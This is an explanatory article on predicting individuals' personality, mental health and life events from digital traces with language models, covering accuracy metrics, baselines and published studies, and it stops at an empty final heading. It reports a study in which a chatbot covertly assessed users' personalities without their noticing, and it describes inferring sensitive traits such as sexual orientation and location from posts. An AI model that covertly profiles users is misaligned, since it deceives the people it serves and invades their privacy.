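# How well language models predict an individual's behavior from digital traces

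## What it means to predict a person, and how accuracy is scored

People who use phones and websites leave records of what they do, such as posts, chats, Likes, purchases and locations, which researchers call digital traces. For well over a decade, researchers have tried to use these traces to work out what individual people are like and what they will do. The early tools were statistical models that count words or clicks. Many of the recent ones are language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to produce more of it. Given a person's messages, a language model can answer written questions about that person. Doctors, advertisers, pollsters and economists all want the answers, but they mean rather different things by "prediction".

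A language model might use a month of one woman's posts, chats, and phone logs of calls, movement and screen time to predict whether she is extraverted, whether she is depressed now, or whether she will have a child within three years.

### Inference, detection and forecast

Extraversion is one of the Big Five personality traits, which psychologists measure by questionnaire (the others are openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism). It changes slowly, so a person's score was already true when she wrote her posts, and estimating it is an inference. Depression comes and goes, but judging whether she is depressed now is also an inference, about her state at the time of the trace, which clinicians would call detection. To answer a question about a child she does not have yet, a model has to make a forecast, a statement about something that happens after the last record it has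 seen.

Medical statisticians make the same distinction. The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a reporting standard for clinical prediction models, separates diagnostic models, which estimate whether a condition is present, from prognostic models, which estimate whether an outcome will occur. *Methodological guidance on clinical prediction models in mental health research* (Costa, de Sousa and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters, using data on 5,372 pregnant women. The most informative clue to a woman's depression score was her score on an anxiety questionnaire from the same sitting. That score can help detect depression, but a midwife cannot use it in early pregnancy to predict who will become depressed later, because it does not exist yet. Keeping only what a clinic would have on file or could easily ask at the start of pregnancy cut the number of usable variables from more than 83 to 15.

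A forecast therefore needs dates for both the data and the outcome. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, specify a forecast by the window in which researchers collect the data, an outcome measured after it closes, and the sample from which the model learns. The time horizon is the gap between the window and the outcome. In their study, the window ran from a child's birth to age 9 and the outcome was school grades at 15. For the woman above, the window is a month and the horizon is three years. Even with these dates, forecasting can be hard to separate from inference. If she is already pregnant in the last week of the trace and her chats mention it, a model can get the forecast right by inferring that she is pregnant.

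Much of the work with "prediction" in its title only infers or detects, and some does not do even that. Stangroome and Perkin (2025), in *Association Is Not Prediction*, reviewed the abstracts of 830 allergy papers with "prediction" in the title. Only 39% of the abstracts reported any measure of predictive accuracy, and 17% reported sensitivity and specificity, which are defined in the next part. Some of the missing figures may be in the full texts. Cao, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Machine Learning Terminology in Medicine, Psychology, and Social Sciences*, cite a review in which 8 of 106 machine-learning studies in primary care had a prospective design. They would reserve "prediction" for models tested on unseen data, and "prospective prediction" or "forecasting" for future outcomes.

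The same habit appears in research on digital traces. *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) cites a review of more than 200 studies of social media and mental health. The review identified the lack of designs that follow people over time as one of two main threats to validity. Economists also use the word loosely. In *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, Gao, Han and Liang (2026) write of forecasting wages and homeownership, but they take the clues and the targets from the same wave of one survey, which is inference in the terms used here.

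Success at inferring a person's current state does not necessarily carry over to predicting a later one. Kua, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *No Transformer Beats Six Covariates*, used essays that British children wrote at age 11, in 1969, to try to forecast which of them would report depressive symptoms at 23. They describe an earlier competition on the same essays, in which one team found that the children's language predicted their psychological health at the time of writing better than sex and social class did, but was not the better predictor of their health years later.

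### Counting hits and misses

For a yes-or-no target, nearly every accuracy figure comes from four counts. In an example with invented numbers, a model predicts which of 1,000 women will give birth, and researchers check the predictions three years later.

| | Had a child | Had no child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flagged her | 140 | 80 | 220 |
| Model did not flag her | 60 | 720 | 780 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

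The base rate is the share of women who have the outcome (200 of 1,000, or 20%). Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of women with the outcome whom the model flags (140 of 200, or 70%). Specificity is the share of women without the outcome whom the model does not flag (720 of 800, or 90%). Positive predictive value, also called precision, is the share of flagged women who have the outcome (140 of 220, or 64%). A flagged woman needs this last figure to judge how likely she is to have the outcome, but it is often missing from the headline.

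F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower of the two. Here it is 0.67. F1 scores from populations with different base rates are not comparable. If the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, were applied to a population in which only 10% of women had a child, its precision would drop to 44% and its F1 to 0.54.

All these figures also depend on the cut-off the researchers choose. Most models produce a score or a probability and flag a person when it is above the cut-off. Any cut-off involves a trade-off between missing people and flagging people wrongly. Costa and colleagues give the example of a standard depression questionnaire for pregnant women and new mothers. A cut-off of 13 points finds only the most severe cases and leaves many women untreated, while a cut-off of 10 or 11 finds more of the women who need treatment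 but also sends many others to a clinic unnecessarily.

AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no cut-off because it depends only on how the model ranks people. It is the chance that the model gives a random person with the outcome a higher score than a random person without it, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Because it depends only on ranking, AUC does not measure calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. Among people to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 30% chance, about 30 in 100 have the outcome. Halving all of that model's probabilities would leave its AUC unchanged, but the outcome would then be twice as common as predicted.

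Targets such as extraversion are scores rather than yes-or-no categories. For these, researchers usually report the correlation, r, which measures how closely predicted and actual scores move together, from 0 for no linear relation to 1 for a perfect one.

### Four baselines

The model in the table correctly classifies 860 of 1,000 women, an accuracy of 86%. A rule that predicts that no one has a child is correct for 800, or 80%, so the model is six percentage points better. Any accuracy figure needs a comparison like this, called a baseline, before it means much. Four baselines recur in this field.

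**Predicting the most common outcome** for everyone means flagging nobody when the target is rare, and this baseline gets more accurate as the target gets rarer. Probability scores can mislead in the same way. Most of the text models that Kua and colleagues tested had a Brier score (the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better) of 0.063. That looks close to perfect, but giving every person the base rate scores 0.064. A sophisticated model can also end up predicting the most common outcome every time. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested how well thirteen language models could predict the behavior and expectations of American households from survey histories. On five of the nine tasks with categories as answers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models, gave the most common answer for every case.

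Age, sex and social position predict a good deal, and they can be inferred from text. Kua and colleagues compared their text models with a baseline of six facts from childhood: sex, father's social class, a parent's psychiatric history, cognitive ability, and two teacher ratings of behavior. This baseline includes more than demographics, but most cohort studies have the data for it. The six facts gave an AUC of 0.737. The best model that saw only the essay reached 0.670 after fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on examples of the task). Four open-weight language models from 2024, tested zero-shot (without such examples), scored between 0.54 and 0.57. Adding an essay score to the six facts brought no detectable gain. This is largely because the fine-tuned models could infer a child's sex and ability from the essays, so their scores overlapped with the baseline. Once the researchers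 removed the part of each score that the six facts explained, the remainder ranked people barely better than chance.

A baseline built from the person's own past behavior weakens published claims more than any other. *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning* (DeMasi, Kording and Recht, 2017) used phone location data to predict whether each person in two small groups was having a stressed or a happy day. Its models easily beat a rule that always guesses the population's most common state, but not a rule that always guesses each person's own most common state. For students' stress, the personal rule was wrong on 29.2% of days and the model on 29.1%. For happiness in the other group, the rule was wrong on 16.5% of days and the model on 18.7%. Mood varies far more between people than it does from day to day in one person, so a model can get most of its accuracy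 by learning who is generally unhappy, even if it can't detect which days are bad. About 77% of the mood-sensing studies the paper reviewed made no comparison with the personal baseline.

Economists routinely use a no-change rule, which predicts that next year's value will equal this year's. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the best language model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had 12.2% less error than this rule on numerical targets. No model beat the rule at predicting the probabilities that people assign to events such as a rise in inflation, partly because more than a quarter of those answers exactly repeated the person's previous one.

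For some outcomes, a simple baseline is to ask people what they intend to do. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch birth-prediction competition in which people's stated plans for children alone gave an F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.76 for the best of 69 models using the whole survey. Asking can't serve as a baseline for extraversion, because the person's own questionnaire answers are usually the target.

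Gao and colleagues supplement these rules with the equivalent sample size, which is the number of real cases an ordinary machine-learning model would need to learn from to match the language model. It was about 600 people for homeownership but only about 20 for hourly wages, so an ordinary model trained on a very small survey would have predicted wages as well. The figure depends on the ordinary model they chose, so it is a comparison like the others, but in more intuitive units.

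### What a correlation of 0.39 means for one person

If a model's extraversion scores correlate at r = 0.39 with people's questionnaire scores, and the two sets of scores are jointly normal, the model would put two randomly chosen people in the same order as the questionnaire about 63% of the time.

Let u be the difference between their predicted scores, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. The difference between their actual scores, on the same scale, is ru + √(1−r²)·v, where v has the same spread as u and is independent of it. Plot u against v, and the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the center. The predicted and actual differences have the same sign inside two opposite wedges, each with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r), out of a full circle of 2π. So

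P(right order) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

For r = 0.39, the arcsine is 0.40 radians and the chance of ranking a pair correctly is 63%, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking four pairs in five correctly requires a correlation of 0.80. Dunlap (1994) proposed this way of reading a correlation in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*. Wuensch (2015), in the teaching note *CL*, repeats Dunlap's example of fathers' and sons' heights, which correlated at 0.40 in data from 1896. If Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's son.

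Without the model, the best guess for anyone's score is the population average, and the typical error is one standard deviation. With the model, the typical error is √(1−r²) of that, or 92% for r = 0.39. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the model reduces the typical error from 10 points to 9.2.

*What Correlations Mean for Individual People* (Mõttus, 2022) sorts people into a low, a middle and a high third on each of two variables. Of the people in the top third on one variable, 43.6% are also in the top third on the other when r = 0.25, and 54.9% when r = 0.50, compared with 33.3% by chance. A correlation of 0.39 is between these two, so a person whom the model places in the top third for extraversion has roughly an even chance of belonging there. Predictions for the middle third are little better than guessing, since even at r = 0.50 only 37.8% of people in the middle third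 on one variable are also in the middle third on the other.

Weak correlations can still matter a great deal in large groups. Mõttus takes the correlation of 0.05 between conscientiousness and health and supposes that it is causal. A program that moved 100,000 people from low to middling conscientiousness would then lift nearly 2,000 of them out of the bottom third for health, though no participant could tell whether they were one of the 2,000.

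### Predicting a group and predicting its members

Suppose 300 of a town's 1,000 adults will move house next year, and a model gives every adult a 30% chance of moving. Its forecast of 300 moves is exact and its calibration is perfect, but its AUC is 0.5 because every comparison between a mover and a stayer is a tie. The forecast gives no information about which adults will move. If the model instead picks 300 adults at random and predicts that they will move, the total is again exact, and the output has the same proportion of movers and stayers as the real town. About 90 of the 300 picks will be right, which matches the 30% base rate.

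Many people use language models to simulate populations, and a simulated population can have the right overall mix of answers even when it gets individuals wrong. *Mind the Gaps* (2026), a paper on these simulations, reports that rich personal data makes it easier to produce plausible totals than realistic differences between individuals, and that training a model to match the overall spread of answers can make it worse at predicting single answers.

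Predicting individuals more accurately can also fail to improve the forecast for the group. Suppose 500 of 1,000 voters back each of two candidates, and a model misplaces 50 voters on each side. It predicts 90% of the voters correctly, and its forecast of the vote share is exact because the errors cancel. Correcting the 50 errors on only one side raises the model's accuracy to 95% but puts its vote share off by five points. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) identifies another cause, in simulations that run a model several times per voter and count the majority answer. Raising a simulated voter's probability of backing the right candidate from 0.55 to 0.95 greatly improves the individual prediction but doesn't change the predicted share, while raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 shifts the share by a whole vote.

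Every individual prediction is in one respect a statement about a group, because a model makes the same prediction for any two people whose data are identical. As Lundberg and colleagues point out, the prediction that minimizes expected squared error is the average outcome among all the people who share those data. The woman at the start will either have a child within three years or not, but if 40% of women with exactly the same month of posts, chats and phone logs do, the best available prediction for her is 40%.

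## How a digital trace becomes a prediction

To estimate someone's extraversion from a month of their posts, a researcher has to turn the posts into numbers and then work out how those numbers relate to extraversion. For most of the 2010s, researchers did this by counting words or clicks and fitting a regression to data from people whose questionnaire scores they already had. Language models added other ways to turn text into numbers, and for some targets they removed the need for people with known scores.

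### From Likes to traits

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) is the best-known early study, and the press often linked it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. It used Facebook Likes, the clicks by which users show approval of a band, a brand or a slogan, rather than posts. Its 58,466 American volunteers had installed myPersonality, an app that offered psychological tests and collected their Likes.

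The researchers began with a table that had one row per user and one column for each of 55,814 Likes, with a 1 wherever a user had clicked that Like and a 0 everywhere else. The table held about 10 million ones, which filled only 0.3% of its cells. A regression on so many nearly empty columns would mostly fit noise, so they shrank the table with singular value decomposition, a piece of linear algebra that finds sets of Likes that tend to go together. It approximates the table R as

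R ≈ UΣVᵀ,

where each row of U describes one user in 100 numbers, each column of V describes one component as a weighted mixture of Likes, and Σ holds the size of each component. If fans of one metal band usually like five others, a single component can stand in for all six columns. This step uses no information about anyone's age or personality.

That information comes in with the regression. For age, the model is

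age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀,

where the Cs are the user's 100 numbers and the βs are the weights that best fit users of known age. For yes-or-no targets, logistic regression passes the same kind of sum through an S-shaped curve to give a probability. The researchers fitted each regression on nine tenths of the users, predicted the remaining tenth, and rotated until everyone had a prediction from a regression that had never used that person's answer.

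The AUC was 0.95 for telling African American from white users, 0.93 for sex, 0.85 for political party, and 0.88 for sexual orientation among men (0.75 among women). The lowest AUC was 0.60, for whether a user's parents had stayed together until the user was 21. For targets measured as scores, the correlation was 0.75 for age, 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion, and 0.39 for intelligence. Correlations for the other three personality traits and life satisfaction were between 0.17 and 0.30.

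Some of these labels are less precise than they sound. Kosinski and colleagues counted men as gay if their profiles listed only men under "Interested in." They describe the party result as separating Democrats from Republicans, but the profile field they list for it sorted 9,752 users into liberals and conservatives. They also point out that the model's correlation of 0.43 for openness is close to 0.50, the correlation between two sittings of the same questionnaire. The two figures are close partly because the questionnaire, which had only 20 questions for all five traits, measured openness rather poorly. For the other traits, the model's correlations were about half of those between two sittings.

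The AUCs are easy to mistake for the share of people classified correctly. According to the abstract, the model "correctly discriminates between homosexual and heterosexual men in 88% of cases". Each "case" is a pair of one gay man and one straight man, and the model gives the gay man the higher score in 88% of pairs. In practice, anyone using the model would have a mixed group of men rather than such pairs, and only 4.3% of the men in this sample counted as gay. At that rate, a group of 1,000 men would include 43 gay men. If the scores of gay and straight men follow bell curves of equal width, about 17 of the 43 highest-scoring men would be gay and 26 straight, a hit rate of 40%. Fewer than 3% of the straight men would score that high, but there are 22 times as many straight men as gay men.

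### From word lists to open vocabularies

Psychologists had been counting words for decades before Facebook, usually with prepared lists. The most popular program, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, sorted words into 64 categories, such as family or anger, and gave the share of a person's words in each. In *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013) instead took the vocabulary from the posts themselves, an approach they call open-vocabulary. They had 15.4 million status updates from about 75,000 myPersonality users who had each written at least 1,000 words.

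Their software split the updates into words, keeping emoticons whole, and then looked for phrases of two or three words that occur together more often than chance would predict. The measure is pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [ p(phrase) / (p(word₁) × p(word₂) × …) ].

If "sick" were one word in 1,000 and "of" one in 50, chance alone would produce "sick of" once in 50,000. A phrase that turns up far more often than that has a high PMI, and the software keeps it. ("Sick of" turned out to be typical of people high in neuroticism, more so than "sick" alone.) After dropping everything that fewer than 1% of users had written, the researchers had 24,530 words and phrases. They added 2,000 topics, which are clusters of words that a program forms by noting which words appear in the same updates. One cluster consisted of the days of the week. A person's use of a topic is

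p(topic | person) = Σ p(topic | word) × p(word | person),

summed over all the words the person used.

They compressed these features much as Kosinski and colleagues had compressed Likes, and for age and personality they fitted a ridge regression, which chooses its weights to minimize

Σ(actual − predicted)² + λΣβ².

The second term penalizes large weights, so a rare phrase doesn't get a large weight just because a few extraverts happened to use it. On the quarter of users held back for testing, a related method for yes-or-no targets identified sex correctly 91.9% of the time, compared with 78.4% for the word lists. Unlike an AUC, this accuracy can be compared directly with the 62% from calling every user female.

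In *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language*, Park, Schwartz and colleagues (2014) developed the method into something closer to a psychological test. They trained a model on 66,732 myPersonality users, recording both how frequently each person used a word and whether they had used it at all. Together with the topics, this made 51,060 features, which they reduced to 5,106 before fitting the regression. They tested the model on 4,824 other users.

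| Correlation with questionnaire score | Word lists (Schwartz and colleagues) | Open vocabulary (Schwartz and colleagues) | Open vocabulary (Park and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Extraversion | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Agreeableness | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Neuroticism | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

These correlations look weak beside the 91.9% accuracy for sex. Some earlier studies had published better-looking numbers by sorting people into high and low scorers and leaving out everyone in the middle. Schwartz and colleagues could get similar numbers that way, but they note that such a model is useless for a new person, because one would need to know beforehand that the person isn't in the middle.

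Some of the error comes from the questionnaire. In Park and colleagues' study, predictions correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.41 on average among users who had answered 100 questions, and at 0.34 among those who had answered 20. The model also distinguished the traits less well than the questionnaire did. Its predictions for different traits correlated with one another at 0.29 on average, compared with 0.19 for the questionnaire scores, so if it rated a person as conscientious, it was too likely to rate them as agreeable as well.

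### Models against friends

Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, compared a model based on Likes with people who knew the user. Their 86,220 volunteers had completed a 100-question personality test and could invite Facebook friends and relatives to rate them on a ten-question version. The model's predictions correlated with the volunteers' own scores at 0.56, and the friends' ratings at 0.49. At those correlations, the model would rank two people correctly in about 69% of pairs, and the friends in about 66%. *Facebook's Infection*, the University of Cambridge's press release, listed how many Likes the model needed to be more accurate than each type of rater: 10 for a colleague, 70 for a friend or roommate, 150 for a parent or sibling and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes.

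The model had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to thousands of other people's answers on the same questionnaire they used to score it, while the friends had no practice. The friends also had only two questions per trait. Park and colleagues found that friends averaged only 0.32 with two-question ratings, and attributed this to the short form, since people who know each other well usually reach 0.40 to 0.60. But Youyou and colleagues checked the friends' ratings in their study against decades of earlier research and found them about as accurate as usual, so a weak set of judges probably doesn't explain the result. Still, a gap of 0.07 on a target that suits the model is weak evidence for the press release's claim that machines can know people better than previously thought.

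Other studies found correlations well below 0.56. *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* (Azucar, Marengo and Settanni, 2018) pooled earlier research and found average correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. Predictions were more accurate when studies combined several kinds of trace or added demographics. A larger review, *Digital data and personality* (2024), found an average correlation of 0.30 for computer predictions across 42 studies. For people rating other people, it found averages between 0.38 for neuroticism and 0.57 for openness. The computer and human averages come from different studies with different participants, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that people judge personality more accurately than computers do, which is the opposite of the 2015 headline.

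### Four ways to use a language model

For each new target, all of these methods need a new set of labelled people, meaning people for whom the researcher already knows the answer. A regression trained to predict openness can't predict income. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) used Likes and status updates from 2,623 Americans whose incomes were known. Its predictions correlated with income at up to 0.43, or 0.49 with socio-demographic data added.

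The smallest change to this method is to keep the regression but replace the word counts with embeddings. A language model can convert any passage into an embedding, a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Word counts don't capture the similarity between "I'm shattered" and "so tired" because the phrases share no words, but their embeddings are close together. Researchers compute an embedding for each of a person's messages, average them, and put the average into a ridge regression like Park and colleagues'. They still need labelled people, but usually fewer, because the language model has already learned from other text which expressions have similar meanings.

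Fine-tuning changes the language model itself. The researcher repeatedly gives it posts from labelled people, compares its predictions with the labels, and adjusts its internal weights slightly to reduce the error. Some versions need less computation because they freeze the original weights and adjust only a small added set. An embedding is the same whatever the target, but a fine-tuned model can learn to pick out the features of a text that matter for depression and ignore those that matter for, say, age.

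In zero-shot prompting, the researcher pastes the person's posts into a prompt, adds a question such as how extraverted the writer is on a scale from 1 to 5, and takes the model's reply as the prediction. The model can link posts to extraversion only through its original training, which will have included a great deal of writing by and about extraverts.

The fourth approach, retrieval, deals with histories that are too long or too expensive to put into a prompt whole. Software cuts the history into passages and stores an embedding of each. When a question comes in, it computes an embedding q for the question and compares it with the embedding p of every passage by the cosine of the angle between them:

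similarity = (q · p) / (|q| |p|).

The prompt contains the question and the ten or twenty passages most similar to it. If the question is whether the woman in the previous section will have a child within three years, retrieval would select messages about babies and her partner and leave out thousands about lunch. Researchers can combine retrieval with any of the other methods, for instance by fine-tuning a model on the retrieved passages.

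### Reddit comments and no training set

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested what language models could infer about people from a prompt alone. They sampled 520 Reddit users who had commented between 2012 and early 2016 in forums likely to contain personal details. They asked nine models to infer eight facts about each user: age, sex, location, birthplace, education, occupation, income and relationship status. Each prompt contained fixed instructions and up to about 3,000 tokens (word pieces) of the user's comments, the most that all nine models could handle. The models had to give three guesses for each fact, with reasons.

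GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, was right on its first guess 85.5% of the time and within three guesses 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%). It got 86.2% of locations and 78.3% of ages right, counting a guess within five years of a known age as correct. Accuracy rose with model size, from 51% for the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 to 66% for the largest.

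In one of the paper's examples, a commuter complains about always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that maneuver. An open-vocabulary regression could learn the same clue only if enough people in its labelled data lived in Melbourne and had written about hook turns. Ordinary anonymization also leaves such clues in the text. After the researchers ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes place names, GPT-4 still correctly inferred about 55% of the locations.

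The 85.5% measures only how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers, because nobody asked the Reddit users for the truth. The researchers inferred the facts from the comments themselves, with the help of forum names and, for hard cases, search engines. Eight facts about each of 520 people would make 4,160, but the test covers only the 1,066 that a reader had inferred with reasonable certainty, about a quarter of the total. It did not measure how well GPT-4 would do on the rest.

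In two smaller experiments, the correct answers came from an independent source. One used data from a 2018 competition to predict an author's sex from 100 tweets, with equal numbers of men and women. GPT-4, given no examples, was right for 90.2% of 1,900 authors, while the winning program, trained on 3,000 labelled authors, had scored 82.2%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Staab and colleagues did not have the competition's test set and used tweets from its training data instead. Still, the 8-point gap is much larger than the spread among the competition's top three entries, which were within 1.2 points of one another. In the other experiment, the model was given a few census fields for a New York resident, such as area, occupation and marital status, and had to predict another field. It nearly matched a conventional model trained on about 100,000 residents when predicting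 birthplace, income and sex.

In 2023, a researcher could use a language model to predict facts like these without a training set, but still needed people whose true answers were known to measure how often the predictions were right.

### What each route needs, and how it fails

The amounts in this table are rough, since they depend on the target and on how strong the signal is.

| Route | Labelled people for training | History per person | Computing |
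|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and regression | Thousands or more | Dozens of Likes, or about 1,000 words | An ordinary server |
| Embeddings and regression | Hundreds or more | A few messages or many | One model pass over every message |
| Fine-tuning | Hundreds or more | Up to the model's input limit | Graphics processors for the training |
| Zero-shot prompting | None | From a few comments up to the input limit | One model run per person and question |
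| Retrieval | None, unless combined with training | Useful mainly for long histories | One pass over the history, then a search and a model run per question |

Counting words requires data from many people because most words are rare. When Schwartz and colleagues looked for words and phrases whose use differed by sex, they found 7 in a random sample of 500 users and 1,489 in a random sample of 5,000. Models built from such counts tend to fail outside the setting they were built in. In 2013, a Like for "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence, for no obvious reason, and it could stop working as soon as different people started liking the page. The meaning of a word can also change with the setting. Schwartz and colleagues repeat a warning that "crude" may be negative in a student essay but neutral in an oil company's report.

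Averaged embeddings work better with new wording but can dilute a decisive statement. If the woman writes "I'm due in May" in one of 2,000 messages, that message has a weight of 1/2,000 in the average.

A fine-tuned model has enough adjustable weights to memorize a small training set. It will also use any shortcut that lowers its error, as Kua and colleagues' models used the children's sex and ability.

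Zero-shot models often get the ranking roughly right but the scale wrong, because they have no information about how common each answer is in the population being studied. GPT-4, for example, scored poorly on income. It tended to guess "low income" first for people with no income, and counting its second guess as well raised its accuracy from 62.5% to 87%. Checking predictions against a few dozen labelled people would reveal an error like this, which a researcher with no labels would miss.

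Retrieval fails when the evidence doesn't resemble the question. A search for signs of depression will find the message in which someone mentions feeling low. It will probably miss that the same person took longer and longer to reply to friends over six months and stopped making weekend plans, because no single message contains that pattern.

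## Predicting personality from writing, chats and phone use

Most recent studies that score personality with a language model prompt it zero-shot and compare its scores with a questionnaire the same people filled in. The studies differ mainly in where the text comes from. Some have a chatbot ask questions related to the traits, some record people talking about their day, and some use what people posted online years ago. Predictions generally get less accurate in that order, although those from one large set of interviews were much less accurate than this pattern would suggest.

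### How a model scores a trait

The simplest prompt is a request for a rating. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025) gave each model a short description of the five traits and a year of one person's Facebook activity, and asked it to rate the person on each trait from 1 to 7 without explaining its ratings. They ran every prompt ten times and averaged the results because a model can give a different rating each time.

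Alternatively, the model can fill in a personality questionnaire as the user would. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) used the BFI-2, a standard questionnaire with 12 items for each of the Big Five traits. The model reads a user's posts and predicts the user's answer to each item on a five-point scale, and the researchers then score the 60 answers as they would a person's. This takes more computation than a single rating, but a narrow question may be easier to answer from a text than a broad one, and errors on single items partly cancel out.

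Either way, the check is the correlation between the model's scores and the person's own. Errors in the questionnaire lower that correlation. If a model's scores correlate at R with the real trait, and a share q of the variation in questionnaire scores reflects real differences between people, the correlation to expect is

r = R × √q.

Short questionnaires have a low q. For one ten-item questionnaire discussed below, the usual estimate of q for openness was 0.43, so even perfect predictions of people's real openness would correlate with their questionnaire scores at only about 0.66.

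### Conversations that draw people out

Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, directly tested how much a chatbot's questions matter. In February 2024, 566 Americans each sent 15 messages to one of three GPT-4 chatbots, assigned at random, and then filled in the BFI-2. They knew they were talking to an AI, but not what the study was about. The first chatbot was told to work out the user's Big Five traits in natural conversation without letting the user know, the second to get to know the user, and the third only to be a helpful assistant. GPT-4 then scored the transcripts.

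The average correlation with the questionnaire was 0.443 for the chatbot that was secretly assessing people, 0.218 for the one getting to know them, and 0.117 for the assistant. These correlations correspond to ranking two random people correctly 65%, 57% and 54% of the time. Asking half the participants to chat naturally and half to use the chatbot however they liked made no detectable difference, so the gain came from the chatbot's side of the conversation. Participants found the covert assessment about as natural and pleasant as the chat with the bot that was getting to know them, so users may not notice when a chatbot is assessing them.

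GPT-4 is now an old model, but there is little evidence on whether newer models predict personality better. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash hold 20 short conversations with each participant, four per trait, on topics such as a recent mistake or a task they had to finish that week. Correlations ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. The study had only 33 participants, so the 95% confidence interval for agreeableness is wide, from about 0.04 to 0.64.

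Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, compared writing prompts aimed at a particular trait with generic ones. People wrote more that was relevant to the trait when given targeted prompts, and the resulting scores agreed better with self-reports. Fine-tuned models did best and zero-shot models worst, though all had some validity.

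When Chawota and colleagues trained models to reproduce evaluations of the texts rather than the writers' self-reports, the average correlation rose to 0.83. Models can evidently learn to judge the text itself, so much of the remaining disagreement with self-reports probably arises because people leave things out of their writing or see themselves differently from how they come across.

### Spoken thoughts and video diaries

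In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) collected speech from more than 160 people without asking them about their personality. Participants in one sample said whatever came into their heads, and those in the other kept daily video diaries. The researchers then had seven commercial models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Llama, answer personality questions as each speaker would.

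The models' scores agreed with self-reports about as well as, or better than, several established benchmarks, including ratings by people who know the person and machine-learning models built for the task. For ratings by other people, the 2024 review in the previous section found average correlations between 0.38 and 0.57, depending on the trait. But the University of Michigan's release, *Say what's on your mind*, acknowledges that Wright and colleagues did not ask the participants' own friends or relatives to rate them. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that compared a model with people directly. In it, 155 Czechs each wrote four short letters, from which GPT-4 judged their personalities less accurately than outside readers did. The writers' partners also did better than GPT-4. Newer models might close that gap, but the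 comparison with published averages can't show that they have.

A second paper, *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026), reused the diaries of 108 participants and shows more clearly how little the models had to work with. Each day, participants spent about a minute describing the day's most significant event, including how they behaved and felt. The average person recorded 15 diaries of 120 words, or about 1,800 words.

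Six models (OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok-3, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B) scored the diaries for signs of psychological problems rather than for the Big Five. Their averaged scores correlated with the participants' daily self-reports at 0.42 across people and at 0.28 across each person's good and bad days. The second correlation, though lower, is in one way more impressive, because a model can't achieve it just by identifying who is generally unhappy.

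Wright and colleagues found that the average of all seven models agreed with self-reports best. If k models each correlate at r with the self-report and at c with one another, their average correlates with the self-report at

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c)).

Averaging personality scores from several language models removes only the errors that the models don't share, and they seem to share most of them. Marengo and colleagues found that scores from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro correlated with each other at between 0.58 and 0.83, depending on the trait. If every pair of models correlated at 0.70, and each model's scores correlated with measured personality at 0.40, averaging seven models would raise the correlation with personality to 0.46, and no number of models could raise it above 0.48.

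The models' trait scores also predicted people's emotions, stress and social behavior, as well as whether they had a mental health diagnosis or had sought treatment. For the diaries, this is partly unsurprising because participants described what they did and felt on the same days that they filled in the surveys. The models were therefore making inferences about days already recorded rather than forecasting. If a woman says in her diary that she argued with her sister, a model can infer the argument without an estimate of how agreeable she is.

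### The interviews that don't fit

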